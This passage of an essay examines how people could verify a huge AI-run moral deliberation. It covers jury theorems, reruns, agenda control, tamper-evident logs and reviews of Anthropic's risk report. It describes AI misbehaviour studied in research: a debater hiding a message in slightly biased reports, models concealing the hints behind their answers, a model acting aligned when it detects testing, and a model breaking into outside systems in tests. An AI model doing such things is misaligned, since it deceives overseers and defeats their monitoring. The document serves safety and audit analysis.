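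Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that voters' opinions should be independent given all their common causes and the fact that determines the right answer. The fact is included because it matters whether voters are right independently, not just whether they answer independently. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influenced the jurors' opinions and made the murder easier, so the defendant's guilt is not itself a cause of those opinions.

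This stricter condition is easier to satisfy, but once people take the common causes as given, they can no longer rely on the other assumption in Condorcet's theorem, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If every run relies on the same misleading book, each of them is probably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

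Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prove a different theorem. They call a problem easy if the shared evidence and circumstances favour the right answer, and hard if they favour the wrong one. Suppose 75% of moral questions are easy, and each run is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. Each run is then right 70% of the time overall. As people add runs, the majority becomes more likely to give whichever answer the shared evidence and circumstances favour, so its chance of being right approaches 75%, the share of easy questions, instead of 100%.

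Under this theorem, larger groups do better only if easy problems are more common than hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend that assumption on the grounds that voters who were wrong more often than right could notice this and reverse their answers. Nobody gets that kind of feedback in moral philosophy. Measuring how strongly errors correlate between real AI systems requires experiments, and most of those use questions with known answers.

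### When a proof settled what agreement could not

In October 2026, AI systems from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced a faster algorithm with a proof in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Anthropic then released its own refutation.

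Experts had agreed on the opposite answer for years before this result, which might look like a successful rerun by a different developer. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch described the hypothesis as "widely believed" in notes from about two years earlier, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He described two other conjectures about the limits of algorithms in the same way, and part of his evidence for all three was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any. AI systems refuted all three within a month. The experts had all drawn the same conclusion from the same failed searches rather than making separate mistakes, which made this a hard problem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense.

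Without a proof, people would have had to weigh the claims of two AI systems against the opinion of most researchers in the field. Because Lean had checked the proof, they only had to make sure that the formal statement was the right one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's proof has the right formal statement, which is slightly weaker than the claimed result but still refutes ETH.

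Anthropic used other instances of the models that wrote its Lean proof to review it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Approval from copies would be weak evidence by itself, because they share almost every cause of error. But Lean, which doesn't work the way the models do, verified both companies' results.

Lean could check whether the critical-level view follows from a set of premises, but not whether the premises are true. For moral premises, agreement between runs may be the best check people have, so they need to choose reruns whose conclusions share as few causes as possible.

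### What each kind of rerun rules out

The simplest rerun changes only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices among possible next words. Other reruns change more than the seed. Each change that leaves the answer the same makes one explanation for the agreement between runs much less likely.

| What changes | Explanation of agreement it rules out | What could still explain it |
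|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Luck in one run | Anything in the model, the prompt or the reading material |
| Order of questions | The order in which the agents met the arguments | The model's training and the choice of arguments |
| Model, from the same developer | A quirk of one model | The developer's data, methods and idea of a good answer |
| Developer | One company's training choices | Public text and methods that many companies use |
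| Starting values | The agents' loyalty to the view they began with | A tendency strong enough to override the view people assigned |
| Human participants | The influence of the people who wrote the prompt, chose the reading or answered the agents' questions | Assumptions that all the participants share |

Starting values are the hardest of these to change convincingly. People could tell half the agents to begin as supporters of the total view, but a model may play that part for a while and then return to what it would have said anyway. If every run ended with the critical-level view, the arguments could have persuaded those agents, or the agents could have never really held the total view. Training some models to hold the total view firmly before the deliberation would be a better test. Reviewers could then check whether those models defend it on related questions.

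Changing everything at once gives the strongest evidence if the answer stays the same, but if the answer changes, reviewers will have little idea why. A planned set of runs can provide strong evidence and also help explain a change. Suppose reviewers vary the order of questions, the developer, the starting values and the human participants, with two options for each, making 16 combinations. They could choose eight so that every option appears in four runs, then compare the four runs that had an option with the four that did not. The eight records would total 80 billion words, but nobody would have to read most of them.

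Reviewers also need to control which runs count. If an operator makes ten runs on a yes-or-no question, at least five will give the same answer, and the operator could publish those five and delete the rest. Reviewers should fix the number of runs in advance and publish every result. They should also start all the runs before publishing any verdict, because later models could learn the verdict in training.

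People comparing the runs also have to decide what counts as the same answer. Two runs might both arrive at the critical-level view, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with a threshold of 2. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 would then be worth plus 5 billion under the first version and minus 10 billion under the second, so the same theory would lead to opposite decisions.

Agreement on a precise answer can be much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the runs choose among 100 equally likely thresholds, are right 70% of the time, and otherwise pick a wrong threshold at random. Two independent runs that choose the same threshold are right about 99.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a yes-or-no question at the same accuracy, because wrong thresholds rarely match. This advantage disappears if a shared bias, such as one toward round numbers, leads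 the runs to the same wrong threshold.

The reasons behind matching verdicts also matter. If all five runs rely on the same argument, people can give that argument to challengers and read the relevant passages themselves. If two runs reach the same verdict from premises that contradict each other, at least one run has a false premise. The verdict may still be right, but reviewers should check whether the runs reached it before producing reasons for it.

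### What disagreement could mean

Suppose six of ten runs favour the critical-level view and four favour the total view. Some runs may contain a mistake. After storing the answers from all ten, reviewers could show each side the other's record and ask it to find the weakest step in that record. If the supporters of the total view discover that they misread an argument and change their minds, an error probably caused the split. Reviewers should still read the argument, because agents might also change their minds when the other side is merely more persuasive.

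Both endpoints might instead be defensible. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal follower of Immanuel Kant, who puts duties first, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who tries to maximise welfare. More skill could then lead different systems in different directions. Each side could restate the other's argument fairly and find no mistake in it, but still weigh the same intuition differently. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is far from certain, and expects that enough philosophical competence would show that some moral theories are true, much as enough competence in biology shows that evolution is true.

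Few people would say that someone who prefers the mountains to the sea has made an error. Such differences are harder to accept in population ethics, because a civilisation may have to act on one answer, and the people it creates or doesn't create have no say in the choice.

The split might also come from the agents' starting values. To find out, reviewers could randomly assign ten runs to start with the total view and ten to start with the critical-level view. If nine of the ten runs in each group finish where they began, the deliberation has mostly preserved the views people put in. If all the runs had begun with the critical-level view, people would have seen 90% agreement and might have mistaken it for convergence.

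Finally, the question may have no right answer, in which case the runs could split because of chance, training or the order of the arguments. But they could also split if there were a right answer that was too difficult for the systems to find. People can't distinguish these cases from the pattern of answers alone.

### When the order of reflection decides its result

A reflection is path-dependent if the same arguments lead to different conclusions when they come in a different order. Suppose one group of agents first considers 2 trillion lives barely worth living. They find it unacceptable that the total view favors those lives, so they adopt a critical-level view with a threshold of 2. Later they learn that this view implies it is better to create one miserable person than 100 people with a welfare of 1. By then they have built a theory around the threshold, so they treat this as a problem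 to explain away. A second group considers the case of the miserable person first, rejects the threshold, and later comes to accept the total view's conclusion about the 2 trillion lives. Each step can seem reasonable given what the agents already accept.

Agents could reconsider both arguments side by side. That would help if the earlier conclusion was only a first impression. It might not help if the agents had changed what they found convincing, because they would apply their new standards the second time. Experiments can measure how often AI verdicts change with the order of questions, but not whether such a change is a mistake, because that depends on what makes a moral claim correct.

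Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the order in which agents read two arguments can't change which conclusion is right, so if two groups read them in different orders and reach conflicting conclusions, at least one group is wrong. Agreement between the groups would be evidence that their conclusion is right, much as matching readings from several thermometers are evidence of the temperature.

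Some realists hold a stronger view called non-naturalism. *The despair of normative realism bot* defines it as the view that moral judgments can be true only if there are facts beyond those of the natural world, and that such facts exist. Non-naturalists need to explain how training would make an AI system sensitive to those facts. Bentham's Bulldog's point about evolution offers a partial explanation, since a general ability to reason may reach truths it wasn't selected to find. An anti-realist can answer that evolution and human text could give people and AI systems the same intuitions even if there were no moral facts. Both sides can therefore explain agreement. They can also explain disagreement, because people have often disagreed about questions that turned out to have an answer.

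We can't use the jury theorems to decide between them either. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct alternative exists. People who use such a theorem to argue that AI systems have found a moral truth have already assumed that there is one to find.

### Values that depend on ideal reflection

Many people who reject realism still think that someone can be wrong about values. On one such view, what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with better information and less confusion. Each rerun could then serve as a forecast of where human reflection would lead. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that this would make the AI systems' task easier, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances.

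It is hard to say which reflection is ideal. A realist can call a procedure good if it tends to find the truth, but on this view the procedure's result is what makes something valuable, so there is no separate truth to compare it with. Someone who knew every relevant fact, which seems a natural requirement, might still have to decide how much a miserable life matters compared with 100 barely good ones. A being able to hold all that information might also be so different from any living person that people would have little reason to defer to its preferences.

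People could choose the procedure they favour today, but they may be as divided about procedures as they are about population ethics, and they might favour one that ends reflection too early. If they choose the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection, their reasoning is circular. Agents who have come to believe the critical-level view have an obvious reason to approve of the reflection that led them to it, so their approval doesn't help justify the procedure. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a statement in a run's output that its method was sound.

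One response is to hope that most reasonable procedures reach the same conclusion. Another is to accept that some questions have no single answer and rely on the conclusions the procedures share. Ten runs might disagree about the right welfare threshold for adding people, while all reject creating people whose lives contain nothing but suffering. That agreement would help with some decisions, but not with whether to add people with a welfare of 1.

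A more ambitious proposal would consider many possible reflections together and let them judge one another's legitimacy. Each reflection would give approval to others, and approval from a reflection that others trusted would carry more weight. The final weights would be a set that stays the same when the approvals are recounted using those weights. For example, if AI systems had seized control during one reflection and no other reflection approved of it, its weight would fall to zero and its own approvals would not count.

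This could remove reflections that had clearly gone wrong, but it might not settle an honest disagreement. Suppose five reflections favour the critical-level view, five favour the total view, and each reflection approves only of the others in its camp. Then any division of weight between the two camps is stable, whether it is 50–50 or 90–10. People would have to choose the division some other way. They could give every reflection an equal vote, but the result would depend on how many reflections of each kind they ran.

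Even if every deliberation reached the same conclusion, not everyone would be obliged to defer to it. Someone with no settled opinion about population ethics would lose little by following it, but someone with a firm conviction might have to give up a value they care about deeply. A moral realist could tell that person that they had probably been mistaken. If there are no independent moral facts, the agreement would show what the person would come to value under certain conditions, and they would still have to decide how much authority to give that future self.

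## The case that inspecting the record is not enough

Suppose the example record is authentic, every passage in it is true and every agent argued fairly. People who hold the fifth view think this would not justify trusting the conclusion, because something outside the text may have determined it. Whoever wrote the prompt may have chosen which options the agents compared and in what order, and perhaps nobody raised the question that mattered most.

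Most of the other checks are bad at catching this kind of agenda-setting because they start from what the agents wrote. Even rerunning the deliberation probably won't reveal an omission if every run starts from the same list of options.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports reruns, also found that majority votes can rank options in a circle. Suppose three equal groups choose among options A, B and C. One group ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the last C-A-B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

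If a chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the result depends on the order.

| First vote | Winner of first vote | Option that enters last | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The option that enters last always wins, with two thirds of the vote. Everyone votes honestly and the chair counts correctly, so no recorded step contains a flaw.

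The agents' majority of 6,100 to 3,900 could have arisen this way. Suppose they also considered a neutral view, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and ranked the three views as follows.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | Total | Critical-level | Neutral |
| 3,000 | Critical-level | Neutral | Total |
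| 3,900 | Neutral | Total | Critical-level |

The agents first vote between the total view and the neutral view, and the neutral view wins by 6,900 to 3,100. The critical-level view then beats the neutral view by 6,100 to 3,900. An audit of randomly chosen votes would confirm this result. Yet 7,000 of the 10,000 agents prefer the total view to the critical-level view, and the agents never voted on that pair.

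Agents who look ahead can change the winner, but the chair still has influence. In the case with three equal groups, if C enters last, the group that likes C least can vote for B in the first round, because B would beat C in the second. A chair who wants C and expects this can put A last instead. Then the group that likes A least votes for C in the first round, and C beats A in the second.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more general result in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). In his model, options vary along two or more dimensions, and each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. The agents might vote, for example, on both the welfare threshold and how much extra weight to give the worst-off people. Unless the ideal points are unusually symmetrical, no option beats all the others, and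 a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. Someone who knew the voters' preferences and controlled the agenda could therefore reach any result, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. McKelvey assumed that voters don't look ahead, however, and a long chain might include proposals odd enough to make a reader suspicious.

This problem can also arise without formal votes. If agents compare moral views two at a time and drop the weaker one each time, the order of the comparisons can determine which view survives.

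### Questions that never come up

Political scientists once argued about a similar limit on what records of decisions reveal. Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way in important public decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also have power when they can keep issues that threaten them from coming up for a decision. They imagined a professor who plans to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. The minutes would show no disagreement about the policy.

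AI agents might stay silent for similar reasons. If their training rewarded them for keeping to the question and agreeing with colleagues, each might leave it to someone else to ask whether the question was a good one, even if nobody intended this.

Omitting only some of the relevant considerations can also mislead. Suppose there are 20 equally strong considerations about the critical-level view, ten for and ten against, and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at 50% and sees all 20 should end at 50%. A reader who sees all ten in favour but only six of those against should end at about 84%, because the odds become 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1. All 16 could be accurate. To correct for the omission, the reader would have to know that four were missing and which side they supported.

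Anthropic ran into an omission of this kind when it searched its test records for cases where Claude had broken into outside computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. That set included a fourth incident, which even a perfect reading of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed. Anthropic noticed the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

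### An accurate debater with a second aim

An opposing AI that checks every statement may not prevent selective emphasis either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that tries to win while also pursuing an aim unrelated to the judge's question. In the paper's example, the debater could use many different selections of true evidence to prove that a bridge is unsafe, and it picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, and the opponent had no reason to dispute that view.

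Holland and colleagues measure the effect with a form of cross-examination in which one debater, Alice, works through a long computation with random steps. At each step she reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and her report determines how often it comes out as 1. Her opponent, Bob, can challenge any report, and the judge then checks it against samples. Because everyone estimates these probabilities from samples, the rules have to tolerate small errors. Alice can use that tolerance to send a message by making every report slightly too high if neglected maintenance caused the damage, and slightly too low if it didn't.

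Holland and colleagues prove that if this shift is smaller than 1/(16d), it hardly affects Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob. The value of d is 150 times K, where K measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. When K is 1, the proof covers shifts smaller than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

One report with such a small shift reveals almost nothing, just as one toss can't show that a coin lands heads 50.04% of the time. But the information in the transcript grows with the number of rounds multiplied by the square of the shift. At the largest shift the proof allows, revealing the hidden fact takes on the order of 6 million rounds. A judge would learn very little from a few thousand rounds, but a record of 10 million passages with one such report in each would be long enough to reveal the fact.

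As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single report. Bob can compare the last W reports with the correct values and average the differences, which mostly cancels chance errors but leaves any steady shift in one direction. The check is designed to catch shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 256 rounds can catch a shift of 1/(16d). When Alice's claim is true, she wins at least 60% of the time if she adds no shift, but less than 1% of the time if she adds one this large.

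A longer window catches smaller shifts, but it also gives the judge more to check. Alice can still keep her shift below the new limit, or perhaps alternate its direction so that it averages to zero. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. They also measure what a transcript reveals rather than what a judge believes, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a hidden pattern would be.

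Moral arguments pose a further difficulty, because the remedy needs correct values to compare the reports with. Nobody knows what share of a fair discussion of population ethics should concern miserable lives. If the agents gave that subject slightly too little attention in every passage, Bob would have no agreed standard to measure the drift against.

### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

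A record can also omit the agents' real reasons. The agents might give ten arguments for the critical-level view, none of which led them to it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found this problem in early language models. When the answer to every example in a prompt was (A), the models favoured (A) on the next question too, then wrote an explanation that didn't mention the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving a supposed answer, and counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation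 isn't a sign of openness.

Models could use those hints without much thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested harder ones. When a model had to work through a hint to use it, its written reasoning almost always showed that work. This is reassuring about complicated arguments, which models may be unable to construct without writing them down, but less so about simple preferences. An agent can find the total view repugnant without writing out any steps, so that reaction could influence thousands of passages without appearing in any of them.

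The reassurance may also be weaker for newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models learn to reason more without writing it out, the written record will leave out more of how they reached their conclusions.

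### What reviewers learned from withheld examples

People can also leave things out of a record when they publish it. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic left some material out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

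Someone could have checked every sentence of the public report, found no error and still thought too highly of the monitoring. A company may have good reasons, such as security, to withhold examples, but readers still lack that evidence. Here, they learned of the gap because an outside group had seen both versions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

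METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later on clearer terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

That section of the report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up was higher than 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with the public version, but a reader who knew only that the figure was below 2 would probably have imagined something lower than 1.97.

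Reviewers of a deliberation record could ask for the same terms. They could then tell the public when an operator had withheld something important. They still couldn't report a consideration that the agents never raised, because it would appear in neither version.

### Opening up the agenda

Defenders of inspection can reply that people should also inspect the agenda. The operator could publish every question the agents took up, every pair of options they compared, and every line of argument they abandoned, with the reason they dropped it.

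In the voting example, this would show a reader that the agents never compared the total view with the critical-level view, and the reader could ask for the missing vote. Comparing every pair takes three votes for three options and 45 for ten. The extra vote wouldn't produce a winner, because the majority preferences run in a circle. But people would learn that the agents had no stable majority, which is more accurate than the verdict they first received.

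A full list of questions could be too long to read. If each of the 10,000 agents took up 20 questions, the list would have 200,000 entries. Somebody would have to merge the duplicates, and could hide an awkward question under a broad heading. Reviewers could check for this by drawing original entries at random and seeing which heading each was placed under.

The list would also leave out any question that no agent asked, so outsiders need to suggest questions too. Philosophers, religious communities and people whom the decision would affect could write down the considerations they expect to matter. They should write these before seeing the record, because reading it might narrow their thinking. AI scanners could then search the record for each consideration, and people could check any that seem to be missing.

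Two groups of outsiders working separately could also help estimate how many considerations both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish, marking and releasing one catch and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one group names 40 considerations missing from the record, and another names 30, including 12 that the first group also named. The first group found 40% of the second group's list. If it found the same share of all the missing considerations, there are about 100. The two groups have named 58 of them, which leaves about 42.

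The true number is probably higher than this estimate, because both groups will tend to name the most obvious considerations, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also gives almost no information about considerations that people are very unlikely to think of. Most of the 58 considerations the groups did name would probably not change the conclusion. Reviewers could find out which ones might by giving them to fresh agents and checking whether the verdict changes.

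Reviewers can vary the agenda too. When ten options enter one at a time, there are about 1.8 million possible orders, but a random sample can show whether the order often matters. If 20 random orders all produce the same winner, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on the share of orders that would produce a different one. A computer can quickly replay the votes from the agents' recorded rankings. If the order also changes what the agents believe, reviewers need to run a new deliberation for each order. All these orders use the same options, so reviewers should also have the agents draw up their own list in some runs.

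None of these measures can prove that a record is complete. Critics of the fifth view can fairly point out that no court or parliament could prove this about its own deliberations either. People accept court rulings and laws partly because they can correct many of them later. Lawyers can sometimes bring new evidence on appeal, and a new parliament can repeal a law. But a civilisation that has created 10 billion people can't reverse that choice if it later discovers a missing consideration. The fifth view is therefore most persuasive for decisions that people can't undo.

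### Judging the deliberator instead

People who hold the fifth view can propose studying the system that carried out the deliberation. If people had good evidence that its agents look for neglected questions, treat opponents fairly and disclose their reasons, they could give some credit to a record they can't fully check. People trust doctors and judges partly in this way. One assessment of the system could also cover many records.

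Behaviour alone can be a poor guide, because a system may act differently when it detects signs of a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented being tested, some of the misaligned behaviour returned.

Internal activity is useful because an AI system may have less control over it than over its writing. It consists of activations, long lists of numbers that a model computes for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into readable text. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another is trained to reconstruct the activation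 from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the original information.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another experiment, the method helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Reviewers could look for similar gaps in a deliberation. If an agent's activations represented a serious objection that its report left out, reviewers would have evidence of possible concealment that they couldn't have found in the text.

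But the descriptions can be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. According to a course outline by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, the researcher Neel Nanda argues that research on models' internals will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

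Even a perfect tool would detect only what the agents had in some sense represented. It could reveal that they thought about animals and chose not to mention them, but it would find nothing if animals never occurred to them. It also couldn't show that the people who wrote the prompt had left out an option.

Length would be a problem here too. The example record contains about 13 billion tokens, so a 100-word description for each would total 1.3 trillion words, about 130 times the length of the record. People would have to read a random sample, ask AI systems to search the rest or rely on a summary. They would also have to decide what to look for, and could leave out the most important question, just as the agents might.

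Judging the deliberator therefore gives people a different problem, which may be easier because they can build test cases with known answers and reuse what they learn. But somebody still has to assess a long argument. Anthropic's report on its own models is one such argument, and it cites experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, and test results. It lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which people would have to discount if they doubted Claude.

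Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. People could not rely on the same limits when judging AI systems that can do centuries of moral thinking in a few days.

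## Is the record authentic and complete?

People who judge the agents instead of the text still rely on transcripts of what the agents did, so all five views need an authentic record. Suppose someone rewrote 200 passages of the example record after the agents finished. A random sample would measure flaws in the edited text. Challengers might attack arguments that no agent made, links in the summary could lead to forged passages, and people might compare reruns with a verdict the agents never reached.

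The record also has to be complete, meaning that it includes everything people and AI systems fed into the deliberation and everything the agents wrote. Every word of a record could be authentic even though the operator had left out the one message that told the agents what to conclude. (No log can include a consideration that nobody raised.)

### Fixing 10 million passages with one short code

Tamper-evident logging lets people detect changes made to a record after it was finalized. It relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always has the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same one.

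The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each passage's hash is calculated from its text and the previous passage's hash. If someone edits passage 5, its hash and every later hash change, so anyone who kept a copy of the last hash can detect the edit. But to check passage 5 against that last hash, a reader has to recalculate every hash in between, which could take nearly 10 million steps.

A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, shortens this check by combining hashes in pairs. A reader can build one by hand with a toy hash function that combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. In this example, passages A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 47, 30 and 85.

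| Hashes combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 225 | 25 |
| C and D | 7 × 30 + 3 × 85 = 465 | 65 |
| The two results | 7 × 25 + 3 × 65 = 370 | 70 (the root) |

The root depends on all four passages. If someone edits C and its hash becomes 31, the result for C and D becomes 72 and the root becomes 91. With this toy function, a forger could keep the root at 70 by changing C's hash to 33 and D's to 78. SHA-256 is useful because nobody is known to have found a way to do this with real texts.

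The log-keeper then signs the root, the number of entries and the time together. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signed data is called a signed tree head.

To prove that C belongs to the record, the log-keeper gives a reader an inclusion proof, made up of D's hash (85) and the combined result for A and B (25). The reader hashes C to get 30, combines 30 with 85 to get 65, and combines 25 with 65 to get 70. That matches the signed root, so C is the passage the log-keeper committed to. The proof also confirms C's position, because the position determines which number goes first in each step.

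In a tree of four passages, the proof for one passage needs two hashes, and each further hash doubles the number of passages the tree can hold. Twenty-four hashes are enough for about 16.8 million passages, so a proof for one passage out of 10 million takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proofs for a random sample of 3,000 passages would take up about 2.3 megabytes, while the whole record would take up roughly 60 gigabytes.

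A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose the log-keeper signed a root of 25 when the record contained only A and B. Later, they sign a root of 70 and provide 65, the result for C and D. A reader combines 25 with 65 and gets 70, so the longer record still begins with the same A and B. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but only dozens for a record of 10 million passages.

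A dishonest log-keeper could sign two different roots and show one to reviewers and the other to the public. Each group's proofs would match the root it was shown, so the groups would discover the deception only by comparing roots. The log-keeper should therefore have to publish every signed root where many people will keep copies.

### From time stamps to website certificates

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, addresses the related problem of proving when a document existed without having to trust whoever stamped it. Each time stamp is linked to earlier ones through hashes, so nobody can insert a backdated document without detection. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later printed a hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* every week. To change an old time stamp without detection, someone would have had to alter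 copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach assumed that the log-keeper might be dishonest. They required it to prove, whenever an auditor asked, that an entry was still present and that the current log was consistent with earlier versions. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a random event was present could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

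Certificate Transparency uses such trees on a large scale. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that the site is genuine. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google's sites. Engineers at Google then designed public logs where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject certificates without evidence that they are in these logs.

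An unlogged certificate is nearly useless to an attacker because browsers reject it. A deliberation log would lack this advantage, because an operator might still learn from an unlogged conversation with an AI system how to phrase the prompt for the logged run.

### Fixing the record before choosing the sample

If operators can still change the record when they learn which passages people will read, they can rewrite those passages and leave the rest alone. Every inclusion proof will still be valid, because it shows only that a passage belongs to the record the operator committed to.

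An operator could also rig the random sample if people use the root to generate it. Suppose 10,000 passages are flawed. A sample of 3,000 misses all of them about 5% of the time, so the operator could add a space to one passage, calculate the new root and sample, and repeat until the sample contains no flawed passages. This would take about 20 tries on average, and each new root would require recalculating only one passage's hash and the 24 above it.

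The random numbers should therefore come from a source that nobody could predict when the operator published the root. Election auditors in Colorado roll ten-sided dice in public. Reviewers of a deliberation could do the same, with supporters of each moral view rolling some of the dice. The operator would then have to provide each chosen passage and its inclusion proof. Reviewers should count a passage as flawed if the operator can't produce it, because otherwise operators could hide the worst passages by claiming to have lost them.

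Frequent signing also limits how long the operator has to edit the text. If the agents deliberate for five days and the log-keeper signs only once, at the end, the operator has up to five days to edit the early passages. If the log-keeper signed a tree head every minute, each one would cover about 1,400 new passages and leave the operator about a minute to change them.

### The 2026 drafts for AI agent records

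In 2026, several people proposed formats for AI agents' records as internet drafts. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF tells readers to cite them only as work in progress.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording what agents write and do. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) focuses on actions with outside consequences, such as payments. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of short entries that contain hashes instead of the agents' text. Emirdag works for VERIDIC and Sharif for CyberSecAI, so both have a commercial interest in such formats.

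| Draft | What operators would log | Who would hold the log | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Messages, use of tools, system events and written reasoning where available | Not specified, but the format works with independent logs | Second version, 31 August 2026 |
| Emirdag | "Material actions", such as payments, contracts and decisions that affect people's rights | An independent custodian | First version, April 2026, with an expiry date of 15 October 2026 |
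| Sharif | Decisions, use of tools, delegation, errors and requests for human help, mostly as hashes | Not specified, but an independent component should write the entries in higher-trust settings | Second version, 19 August 2026, which expires on 19 February 2027 |

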